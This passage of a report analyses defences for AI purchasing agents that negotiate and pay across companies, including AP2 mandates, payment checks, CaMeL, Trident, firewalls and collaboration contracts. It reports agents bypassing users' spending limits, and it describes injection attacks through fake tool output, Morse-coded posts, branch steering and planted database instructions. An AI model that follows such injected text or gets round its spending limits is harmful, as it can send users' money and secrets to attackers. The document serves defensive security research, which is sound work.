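AP2's designers anticipate this problem. Their answer is that even if an injected agent makes a poor purchase, the limits in the open mandate keep the worst-case financial and logical effects "strictly bounded". For money, the bound is easy to calculate. If $m$ is the most the agent can spend in one payment, $n$ is the number of payments the mandate allows and $B$ is the total budget, if there is one, then the most the agent can spend is

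$$E = \min(B,\ n \times m)$$

Suppose the hotel group also uses its agent to buy routine supplies, and gives it a reusable authority to spend up to €50,000 a day for 30 days. With no total budget, this exposes $30 \times €50{,}000$, or €1.5 million. A single-use authority for €50,000 exposes only that amount. Adding a total budget of €200,000 to the reusable authority limits the exposure to €200,000.

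An attacker would need a month of undetected payments to take the full €1.5 million. If the finance department reviews all payments every seven days and can spot a false one, the loss before discovery is at most €350,000. This bound is useful because the finance department can set it in advance without predicting how an attack would work.

But the hotel group gets a limit only if it asks for one. In AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the maximum number of payments, the total budget and the expiry date are all optional. A mandate for daily payments with none of the three has no upper limit on total spending.

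The single-use figure also holds only if someone enforces single use. AP2 forbids the shopping agent from signing another order under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. The payment companies may refuse overlapping orders, but the security rules do not require them to. The limit can therefore depend on the agent's compliance, which is weak protection in a protocol that treats the agent as a potential attacker. If two orders got through before anyone noticed, the hotel group would pay €100,000 under a €50,000 authority. It should choose a credential provider that records each use and refuses the next one.

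Units are another possible source of error. The documentation defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but its example shows a maximum of 100.50. It gives no unit for the total budget. If the hotel group's software wrote a budget of €200,000 as 20,000,000 cents and the credential provider read the number as euros, the agent could spend up to €20 million. Careful testing between the two companies would catch this error, and a published correction would prevent it. The bound also holds only if the checking code has no serious faults, and Louck found structural flaws in AP2's sample code.

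Even a perfectly enforced limit has to leave room to negotiate. The hotel group's agent needs authority to spend up to €1.2 million because it might have to pay €120 a lamp, so the limit cannot prevent the €190,000 loss from ordering at €119 a lamp.

The claim about logical effects is weaker than the claim about money. AP2's standard checkout limits cover which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy, in what quantity, but not the terms of sale. The supplier's signed basket can include terms, such as the returns policy in the documentation's example. If a supplier added a two-year exclusivity clause, no standard limit would stop the agent from signing it. A promise that the agent made in an earlier message would not appear in the mandates. AP2 allows others to define new kinds of mandate and limit, so an industry group could create one for exclusivity and renewal clauses. Suppliers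 could then refuse any such promise that came without it.

Neither the €50,000 authority nor the €1.5 million one limits what the agent discloses. An open mandate could even reveal the hotel group's secret ceiling of €120 per lamp, because the lamp mandate allows €1.2 million for 10,000 lamps. AP2 requires the agent to show each company only the limits that company needs, but payment companies need the payment limit. In the documentation's example of an autonomous purchase, the merchant's payment processor receives the open payment mandate, and AP2 allows a merchant to be its own processor. A supplier that processes its own payments could therefore learn the ceiling after the sale and use it in the next negotiation.

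For an order this large, it would be better for the manager to approve the final basket in person. The manager could then read the terms, and the agent would not need an open mandate. The review would take very little effort relative to the size of the order.

### Checking each payment before it runs

A company can also place a permission check inside its own system, between the agent's request to pay and the payment. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested how much such a check adds to the model's own resistance to attacks. The attacks came from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, where participants tried to talk a simulated bank's payment agent into sending money where it should not. Uchibeke collected 4,371 attempts and replayed them on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with and without the check.

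The check was deterministic code that compared each transfer with a written policy. Policies ranged from one that allowed any recipient to one that allowed no payments. The informative results come from three policies between these extremes, which allowed payments to one or three approved recipients, up to a maximum amount:

| | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
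| Runs with a request to pay | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs that paid a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The check refused 187 of the 25,640 transfers it evaluated, so its perfect score did not come from refusing everything. It refused 148 of them because the recipient was forbidden, and most of the others because they broke a limit or had an invalid amount.

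Forbidden payments were rare even without the check, at 0.18% of runs, and five of the 14 models never made one. The attempts came from 790 contest sessions, but just 24 of those sessions produced all 140 forbidden payments, and one produced 67. Because runs based on the same session are not independent, Uchibeke calculates the uncertainty by session, and estimates that at most 0.38% of sessions would lead to a forbidden payment with the check, compared with the 3% that did without it.

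Most of the successful attacks used the same form of data injection. In eight sessions, attackers included fake output from the bank's recipient-verification tool in their messages, showing that the payee had already been approved. This fooled seven of the models and accounted for 112 of the 140 forbidden payments. It had no effect on the check, which compared the actual recipient with the approved list without using the conversation. The check therefore didn't need to recognise an attack, unlike the filters that Choi and colleagues' data injections defeated, which looked for commands.

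The experiment also illustrates a limit of such a check, which cannot stop an unwanted payment that the policy allows. Under the strictest of the three policies, models without the check requested a payment in 79.4% of runs, nearly always to the approved recipient. With the check, they requested payments about as often, and it let almost all of them through, as the policy required. Uchibeke did not determine whether the payments had a legitimate purpose. Since every conversation came from someone trying to abuse the agent, some of the 25,370 completed payments may well have been authorised but unwanted.

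Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but others can verify his counts because he released the data and scored the outcomes from the recorded transfers. The test included no ordinary customers, so it did not measure how often the check would refuse a legitimate payment. It also covered only one payment tool in a simulated bank. In the lamp purchase, a similar check would reliably stop a payment to an unknown account if the hotel group's list of accounts was correct. If a supplier tricked the accounts department into adding a false account to the list, the check would approve every payment to that account.

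### When an attacker can change the limit

A spending limit fails if the agent can remove it. In tests at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten frontier models bypassed users' spending limits when able to, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). An agent that can spend money should therefore be unable to approve changes to its own limit.

Outsiders can sometimes change the limit too. In a theft reported in May 2026, an attacker used Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions, to take about $150,000 in digital tokens. Bankrbot's operator, Bankr, had automatically created a wallet for Grok. Bankr's founder said in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that only Grok's account on the social network X controlled it.

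The attacker first gave the wallet a unique digital token that worked like a membership pass. According to the security company Giskard (2026), the pass let the wallet bypass Bankr's standard transfer limits. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code on X and asked Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply reportedly contained a plain-English payment instruction to Bankrbot, which treated it as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The founder said that about 80% of the funds had come back and that the rest was in dispute.

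Some details remain uncertain because the attacker's message is no longer online, and CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that its reporters could not examine it. If the accounts are right, this was a confused deputy attack that went through two agents. Grok did an ordinary translation, and Bankrbot obeyed an account that did control the wallet. An identity check would have passed because the instruction came from Grok's genuine account, even though the attacker had written it.

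A list of approved recipients would have stopped the transfer unless the attacker's wallet was on it. A cap on the amount would have reduced the loss, but only if the attacker could not lift it. Bankr apparently had transfer limits, and a gift from a stranger was enough to bypass them. A cap on each transfer would also need a daily limit, because with only a $1,000 cap per transfer, the attacker could have taken $150,000 in 150 transfers.

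An agent can also send money to the wrong place without an attacker. Another AI agent, Lobstar Wilde, made a token transfer that reports described as an error. Recipient and amount checks work the same way in such cases because they compare the payment with a rule, whatever its cause. A cap would block an oversized payment whether it resulted from a misplaced decimal point or a thief's instructions. Neither check would catch a mistaken payment of a normal amount to an approved supplier.

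### What insurance could cover

If a check fails or was never installed, the hotel group may want compensation from the company that supplied its agent, but it might not get much. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the business terms OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 capped their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a customer paying €2,000 a month could recover at most €24,000.

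The researchers propose a form of insurance in which the agent's provider makes specific promises, for example that the agent will never pay an account outside an approved list, and deposits money to back them. A program $\phi(T;\theta)$ checks whether the agent broke the promise, where $T$ is the record of what the agent did and $\theta$ holds the settings, such as the list of accounts. A contract on a blockchain holds the deposit and a cryptographic hash of the rule, so the provider can't quietly change the promise later.

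If the hotel group believes the agent broke the promise, it files a claim and posts a bond, which discourages frivolous claims. The provider then has three days to send the record to an independent verifier. The verifier checks that nobody has altered the record and runs the program. If the agent broke the promise, or the provider fails to produce a matching record, the hotel group receives a fixed payout and gets its bond back. Otherwise the provider keeps the bond.

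This scheme could cover a payment to an unapproved account or one above a cap, and Hua and colleagues implemented example rules against both. It would not cover a price of €119, because no program can determine from the record that the supplier would have accepted €100. A leaked ceiling would also be hard to cover, because the example rule on sharing data forbids sending it to recipients outside a list, and the supplier has to be on that list for the two sides to trade. An exclusivity promise in an ordinary message would leave a record, but interpreting it would take judgement, and the scheme deals only with rules that a program can apply.

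Many existing agents keep records that are too vague even for these rules. In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. It often missed cases where a user's permission appeared only in conversation. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and important actions as structured data, detection rose to 79.8%. The false-positive rate was 6.7% before the change and 7.4% after. An insurer would have to price in both missed violations and false alarms. The tests covered many kinds of rule, so a simple check of an account number would probably do better.

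The payout can also be much smaller than the loss, because it is a fixed sum and each promise pays at most once per session. If the hotel group lost €50,000 to a false account and the payout was €10,000, it would bear the other €40,000. The deposit may be too small to cover every claim. In one of the paper's examples, the provider deposits ten times the payout, enough for ten claims. If a poisoned product sheet fooled 30 customers using the same agent in the same week, 20 of them would have to wait until the provider added more money.

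A dishonest customer could also arrange for a friendly supplier to trick its agent into a forbidden payment, then get the money back privately and claim the payout as well. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because they think an agent should keep its promises even when someone tries to make it break them. An insurer would probably be less willing to accept it. A program that can prove afterwards that a payment broke a rule could usually have blocked the payment beforehand, so an insurer could require the hotel group to install that check first and cover only the cases in which it failed.

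## Defences at the boundary between organisations

By the time software checks a payment, the purchasing agent may already have revealed the hotel group's ceiling or agreed to a poor price. To prevent this, the hotel group has to control what its agent receives from the supplier and what the agent can send back. It can build some of these controls alone, but others work only if the supplier takes part.

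### The limits of detection

The simplest defence is a detector that scans each incoming message and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Detectors stop many known attacks. In the six-agent system that Paul and Nandy tested, a filter at each agent's boundary reduced the success rate of indirect injections from 43% to 9.5%.

A supplier can reword a message that a detector has blocked. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that a defender has to anticipate every phrasing of a manipulation, while the attacker needs only one that the detector misses. Developers often test detectors on fixed collections of attacks. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) argues that this gives a false sense of security, because it doesn't test the defence against attackers who adapt to it.

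In commerce, the more basic problem is that a harmful message may contain nothing abnormal. A detector strict enough to block a question about the installation budget would also block honest suppliers who ask it. A detector that scans each message separately would miss five harmless answers that together reveal the price ceiling. Data injections got past the filter that Choi and colleagues tested because they contain no commands to detect.

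A detector is still useful as an alarm. Each failed attempt it catches gives the hotel group a reason to drop the supplier and evidence if there is a dispute.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, keep untrusted text away from the model that selects the agent's actions, so they don't depend on recognising attacks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL does this with two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program that sets out every step. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and fills in values for the program, but it has no tools. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

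For the lamps, the program might fetch three quotes and have the quarantined model extract the price from each. The program would then pick the lowest price under €120 and place the order. A command hidden in a product sheet would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot send messages or place orders. The quarantined model could still return a false price.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a way to check CaMeL's program before it runs. It also describes the two labels that CaMeL attaches to each value, one recording the value's sources and the other its permitted readers. The hotel group could use the source label to forbid payments to any account number that came from an invoice, and the reader label to keep rival quotes out of emails to the lamp supplier.

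FIDES also labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and hides untrusted values from the planning model. The planner does not have to write the whole plan in advance, but if it reads untrusted text to choose its next step, the rules then stop it from taking sensitive actions.

*Trident* (2026) compares CaMeL and FIDES with an undefended agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. With GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded 34.1% of the time against the undefended agent, never against CaMeL and 0.1% of the time against FIDES. But without any attack, CaMeL completed only 42.3% of its tasks and FIDES 25.8%, compared with 82.5% for the undefended agent.

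CaMeL may reduce task completion less as models improve. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### Why a negotiation is hard to plan

The main objection to using CaMeL for open negotiation is that a program written in advance cannot respond sensibly to something its author didn't foresee, such as an offer of a different lamp with a longer warranty. It can still haggle over a price, for example by accepting any offer below €105 and otherwise raising its bid by €2 until it reaches a limit.

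*Trident* measures how serious the problem is with a new benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on text the agent has not yet read. In the paper's running example, a manager forwards an email from a caterer and the user asks the agent to handle whatever the email requests. With GPT-4.1 and no attack, CaMeL completed 7.4% of the tasks and FIDES 4.4%. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs, with and without attacks, its rules blocked a call that contained nothing from an attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data.

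One response is to write plans with many more branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer, with plans that average about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. Plans of that size could cover many of the turns a negotiation might take. But the supplier's messages would still determine which branch the program followed, a problem researchers call branch steering. For example, if the program pays up to €118 when the supplier reports a shortage, the supplier could get that price by falsely reporting one.

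*Trident* itself takes another approach, letting the agent replan but measuring how much the untrusted text can influence it. The design uses three models. A planner chooses the actions but never reads the supplier's text. A second model reads the text and answers the planner's questions in a fixed format, but has no tools. A third writes the rules, using only the owner's instructions and other trusted information. Ordinary code checks the output of all three.

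An answer with $n$ possible values costs $\log_2 n$ bits. Suppose the planner asks whether the supplier's message contains a firm offer, which costs one bit, and which of four lamps the offer is for, which costs two. Whatever the supplier wrote, its answers can then lead the planner in at most $2^3$, or eight, directions. In general, if the administrator sets a budget of $\beta$ bits for answers and $\sigma$ bits for other signals, such as whether a request failed, an attacker can choose between at most

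$$2^{\beta + \sigma}$$

visible sequences of actions, with everything else held constant. The price itself stays sealed. The planner can copy it into an order without reading it, and ordinary code checks that it is below a cap. A sealed account number from an email cannot go into a payment at all, because the rules accept only accounts from the company's own supplier records.

The researchers proved this bound and checked the proof by computer, but it is loose in practice. A typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for other signals. Even 24 bits in total allows almost 17 million sequences, and a single bit can do harm if it selects a harmful action that the rules permit. The budgets never ran out in the main experiments, so the protection came from sealing the text, enforcing the rules and asking the user to approve exceptions.

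Trident completed 54% to 74% of the new benchmark's tasks under attack, depending on the model. Attacks succeeded 3.4% to 4.8% of the time when the user approved every request, and never when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. The best attack designed specifically to defeat Trident succeeded 10.0% of the time against GPT-4.1 when the user approved everything, but a user who rejected the requests showing the attacker's action would have stopped all such attacks.

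This is a substantial answer to the objection, but it has two weaknesses for the lamp purchase. Under attack, Trident completed only 22% to 41% of the 18 tasks where the text determined which actions to take, as a supplier's messages often would. Its guarantee also covers actions but not secrets, so an agent could stay within both budgets and still tell the supplier its ceiling.

### Turning the supplier's text into fields

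Abdelnabi and colleagues restrict the conversation between the agents with two firewalls, one for text from the other company's agent and one for the user's own data.

The incoming firewall uses a small artificial language for each kind of business, $\mathcal{L} = (\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{V}, \mathcal{T})$. Here $\mathcal{K}$ is a list of permitted fields, $\mathcal{V}$ gives the values each field may take, and $\mathcal{T}$ gives a type, such as a number or a date, where nobody can list every value. Every message goes through three steps:

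1. A language model converts the message into fields and values.
2. Ordinary code deletes any field that is not on the list, and any value that is not permitted or has the wrong type.
3. The software replaces names with placeholders, such as "hotel_1". It restores the real names when the user's agent replies.

The first step needs a language model because people and agents can write the same price or date in many ways. An attacker might fool this model, but it can pass on only what the code in the second step accepts.

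Suppose the lamp supplier offers its Aurora lamp at €112 for 10,000 units, with delivery on 1 March. It adds that copper prices are about to jump and that the hotel group's finance department has cleared the agent to share its limit. It also asks for the budget, so that it can look for a better deal. A firewall for buying goods might treat the message like this:

| Part of the message | Field after step 1 | Result of the checks |
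|---|---|---|
| Aurora lamp | Product name | Becomes "lamp_1" |
| €112 each | Unit price and currency | Kept |
| 10,000 units | Quantity | Kept |
| Delivery on 1 March | Delivery date | Kept |
| Copper is about to jump | Reason to hurry | Deleted, no such field |
| Finance has cleared the agent to share its limit | Buyer's approval | Deleted, no such field |
| What is your budget? | Budget needed: yes | Depends on the list |

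The purchasing agent never reads the forged approval or the warning about copper. The last row shows that this defence depends heavily on the list of fields. In the paper's own travel example, the code deleted a request for the user's employer but kept a request for the budget, because travel agents often need one. A hotel group that wants to hide its spending limit should take that field off the list.

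### Making the agent's own data less specific

The other firewall sits between the user's records and the user's agent. When the agent looks something up, a language model rewrites the result according to fixed rules before the agent receives it. The model replaces a home address with "Paris area" and an age with "adult", and removes passport details. It receives only the rules and the raw data, so a supplier cannot use messages to make it reveal more.

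Abdelnabi and colleagues limit the information the agent receives rather than filter its replies, because a filter on replies would work on text that the other side had already influenced. If the purchasing agent is given only the requirement that delivery be complete by the end of March, it cannot reveal that the hotels open on 14 April.

The price ceiling is harder to handle, because an agent given only a "mid-range budget" cannot judge an offer of €118, while one given the exact limit may reveal it. In one of the paper's examples of a blocked attack, an estate agent pushed a house priced at $485,000 on a buyer with a budget of $450,000. The buyer's agent correctly refused, but asked for options within "$400-450K", which gave away the buyer's limit. The hotel group could give its agent a target of €105 and keep the €120 ceiling in separate software that only approves or rejects offers.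 A leak from the agent would then reveal the target rather than the ceiling, although the supplier could still learn something from which offers the software accepted.

### What the firewalls achieved

The researchers tested the design on the 864 attacks in ConVerse. Three models took the tests in all three of its domains:

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded: without firewalls | With firewalls | Security attacks that succeeded: without firewalls | With firewalls |
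|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 10.2% | 60.4% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9% | 16.8% | 10.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9% | 10.2% | 23.9% | 1.0% |

These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably start from lower rates. The size of the improvement is still impressive, because the attacks are plausible business requests that a detector would struggle to recognise as attacks.

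In travel-planning tests with GPT-5, converting incoming text alone reduced the success rate of security attacks from 55.3% to 1.1%. Both firewalls helped against privacy attacks, which succeeded 88.5% of the time with no firewall, 29.3% when data was made less specific, 20.7% when incoming messages were converted, and 7.8% when both were done.

Making data less specific also worked much better than a filter that either passes or blocks a whole record. In a direct comparison, privacy attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against such a filter and 5.5% of the time against the two firewalls. The filter failed because the most useful records also contained private details.

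The effect on task quality was small and mixed. In the privacy tests across all domains, the average rating of GPT-5's plans rose from 7.99 to 8.35, perhaps because the agent had less irrelevant material to read. But the share of the user's needs that the plans covered fell from 96.6% to 91.5%. In the security tests, coverage fell by less than one percentage point.

The other side's agent could change its approach during a conversation, but nobody designed attacks specifically against the firewalls. This matters because the researchers criticise detectors for failing against attackers who adapt. The code in the second step deletes unlisted fields whatever their wording. But a supplier that knew the list could plan its attack around the permitted fields, and the 3.4% rate may understate how often such an attack would succeed.

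### Whether manipulation still has a channel

The design by Abdelnabi and colleagues largely keeps out commands, forged approvals and emotional pressure, because it has no field for them. A hostile partner can still manipulate through its offers, so their claim that "manipulation has no channel through which to arrive" is too broad.

A false price or date fits its field as well as a true one, so a fraudster's offer of €85 a lamp would pass every check and look better than an honest offer of €112. The researchers acknowledge that the firewall may make this problem worse, since a bare number gives the agent less reason for suspicion. They suggest comparing numbers with a trusted source and flagging implausible ones, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris at €30 a night. The hotel group could do the same with lamp prices, but it would need another way to check the delivery date.

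The model that does the conversion can also introduce an error. If hidden text in a quotation caused it to record €102 instead of €112, the code would accept the number because it is a valid price. To catch this, the hotel group could have ordinary software compare the agreed price with the supplier's signed order before committing.

A supplier can also steer the buyer through its choice of valid values. A price between €80 and €120, in whole cents, and a delivery date within the next year allow about 1.46 million different offers. The supplier can start with a high price so that a later one seems reasonable, leave out its cheapest lamp, or offer a good price only with an expensive service plan. About three-quarters of the security attacks that still succeeded worked this way, mainly in insurance, where the selling agent proposed valid products that the user did not need. No format can prevent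 this, because an honest seller also has to choose among valid values.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the rules after reading example conversations for two fictional users in each domain. The rules worked nearly as well for two other users, with GPT-5's rate for privacy attacks on travel planning rising only from 6.4% to 9.1%. But the researchers do not guarantee that the rules are complete. Past conversations also show what people did, which may differ from what they would want. If the hotel group's buyers used to tell suppliers their budgets, the software would learn to treat that as normal.

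The outgoing firewall also makes each fact less specific, but it does not calculate what the facts reveal together. A supplier that knows the region, the number of rooms and the approximate opening date may be able to work out which hotel is opening.

If the supplier offers to lease the lamps or take back the old ones, the code will delete the offer because it has no field for it, and the purchasing agent will never see it. Someone at the hotel group has to notice that the field is missing and add it, which also gives future suppliers another way to influence the agent. The design therefore works best for repeat purchases of standard goods. A dispute over cracked lampshades would still need free text, and probably a person to read it.

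Because the design assumes clean records, the hotel group should also pass rival suppliers' quotes through the incoming firewall before storing them.

### Controls that need the supplier's cooperation

The hotel group can install both firewalls without telling the supplier, which can go on writing ordinary prose. It cannot do the same with every control. Reid and colleagues divide controls between organisations by who is in a position to act:

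| Who can act | Examples |
|---|---|
| The company that deploys the agent | Filter messages, restrict the agent's tools, require a person's approval for large commitments |
| The companies together, through their agreement | Define terms, test their agents jointly, set standards of conduct, decide how to settle disputes |
| Whoever runs the shared marketplace or network | Enforce message formats, carry origin tags, verify claims, provide a test environment |

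**Shared message formats.** If both companies send messages with typed fields from the start, the hotel group doesn't need a model to interpret the supplier's prose. A marketplace can reject messages that don't fit the format, but the two agents may still interpret a field differently. For example, "delivery on 1 March" could mean arrival at the port or at the hotels. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agreement define terms such as "delivery" and "place order".

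**Proofs of a single claim.** Cryptography can let one side prove a fact without revealing the information behind it. A buyer could prove that it has sufficient funds without showing its bank balance, and the supplier could prove that it has at least 10,000 lamps without disclosing its full stock. A poorly chosen claim can still disclose too much. A proof that the hotel group had exactly €1.2 million to spend would reveal its ceiling, as an open mandate would. A proof is also only as reliable as the records behind it, so a supplier with false stock records could prove a false claim.

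**Origin tags.** Each piece of text can carry a label that records where it came from, and every agent that handles the text must preserve the label. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that an attack can succeed when one agent fails to do so. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its instructions for the agent that sends messages, which treated the whole text as a trusted request and emailed the data to the outsider.

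The researchers' solution gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data, and an interpreter that keeps data out of the instruction channel. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tests with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and none with the two channels. The hotel group could use this design between its own purchasing and payment agents. The design does not transfer directly to trade with a supplier, because each agent in the test treated the one above it as its trusted user. The researchers leave communication between equals for future work.

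A dishonest supplier could also falsely tag its own text as coming from a laboratory. Requiring the laboratory's signature would expose this. Paul and Nandy found that signing messages reduced successful injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%, because agents quarantined anything unsigned, but their agents all belonged to one system. A hostile supplier can validly sign its own hostile message, so signatures and tags mainly protect the hotel group from impostors and from attacks that honest partners pass on.

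**Joint testing.** Reid and colleagues recommend that companies deliberately compromise one agent in a shared test environment and observe whether the attack spreads. Neither company can learn this by testing only its own agent. However, the supplier would learn how the hotel group's agent fails. An independent tester could avoid this by running the exercise and telling each company only about its own weaknesses.

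**Contract terms.** A contract can prohibit hidden instructions and false claims of authority, name an arbitrator, specify what counts as evidence and give each side time to cancel a large order. These terms make it easier for the hotel group to recover its money, but only as fast as people can settle the dispute. They do little about a leaked ceiling, which the supplier can exploit without leaving proof.

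### Collaboration contracts

A shared rule-checker could enforce some of these terms while the two companies trade. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, propose one that keeps a permanent record of what each company has agreed to do. Agents can propose anything, but a proposal has no effect until the rule-checker accepts it.

To make an agreement, the agents negotiate a complete set of terms. The rule-checker then works out which companies have to confirm them, and each confirms through its own authorised business system. Every confirmation contains a hash of the exact terms, so changing any term later invalidates the confirmation. If the sales agent writes in a chat that the hotel group has accepted two years of exclusivity, the claim creates no obligation in the shared record.

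The same protection applies to amendments. Suppose a closed road delays the lamps, and the supplier proposes a new delivery date in a document that omits its duty to replace broken lamps. The rule-checker takes the list of existing duties from its own record, not the proposal, and rejects the amendment unless it deals with every outstanding duty, including those not yet due. In tests targeting this kind of omission, the outcome was correct 74% of the time with the rule and 32% without it.

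Other results were weaker. A rule about duties that depend on a future event appeared to make outcomes worse, and the researchers could not determine why. In 477 paired cases, they found no difference between their software and a more conventional modular system with the same functions. The evidence therefore supports checking amendments against the full record more than it supports this software.

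The rule-checker treats messages, proposals and evidence from either company's language model as possibly malicious. It does trust the companies' identity and approval systems, the agreed sources of facts, such as an inspector or a carrier, and its own code. That trust could be misplaced. If the hotel group's approval system automatically confirms whatever its purchasing agent requests, an attacker only has to fool the agent. If the carrier falsely reports a delivery, the false report will enter the record with supporting documentation.

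Wang and colleagues did not test the design against prompt injection, collusion, denial of service or message bypass. In a denial-of-service attack, a supplier might submit hundreds of invalid amendments to delay a genuine one. In a message bypass, the supplier might persuade the hotel group's warehouse agent to return goods without consulting the contract. The rule-checker can prevent this bypass only if the warehouse software refuses to act without a valid entry in the record.

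### What each defence leaves open

No single defence covers over-disclosure, over-release and false facts. The hotel group would need to combine several:

| Defence | Over-disclosure | Over-release | False facts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack detector | Some protection | Some protection | None | Reworded attacks and ordinary-looking questions |
| Fixed plan with data tracking (CaMeL) | Can keep a value from forbidden readers | Blocks unplanned actions | None | Open negotiation, and steering between planned branches |
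| Measured influence (Trident) | None | Blocks forbidden actions and refers exceptions to a person | Caps some values | Leaked secrets and mistaken approvals |
| Typed incoming messages | Removes pretexts and unlisted requests | Removes commands and pressure | None | Harmful but valid offers, and deals that have no field |
| Less specific data | Removes details before the agent receives them | Some indirect protection | None | Secrets the agent needs, and combinations of vague facts |
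| Payment limits and recipient checks | None | Block forbidden payments | None | Poor deals within the limits, and promises |
| Proofs of a single claim | Let each side withhold the details | None | Confirm chosen facts | False underlying records |
| Origin tags and signatures | Some protection against passed-on attacks | Some protection against passed-on attacks | Identify the source | A partner that lies under its own name |
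| Joint tests and contract terms | Find weaknesses and discourage abuse | Help to recover losses | Penalise lies that the buyer can prove | Harm that leaves no evidence |
| Collaboration contracts | Little | Block commitments the company has not confirmed | Require evidence from agreed sources | Dishonest sources, automatic approval and the untested attacks |
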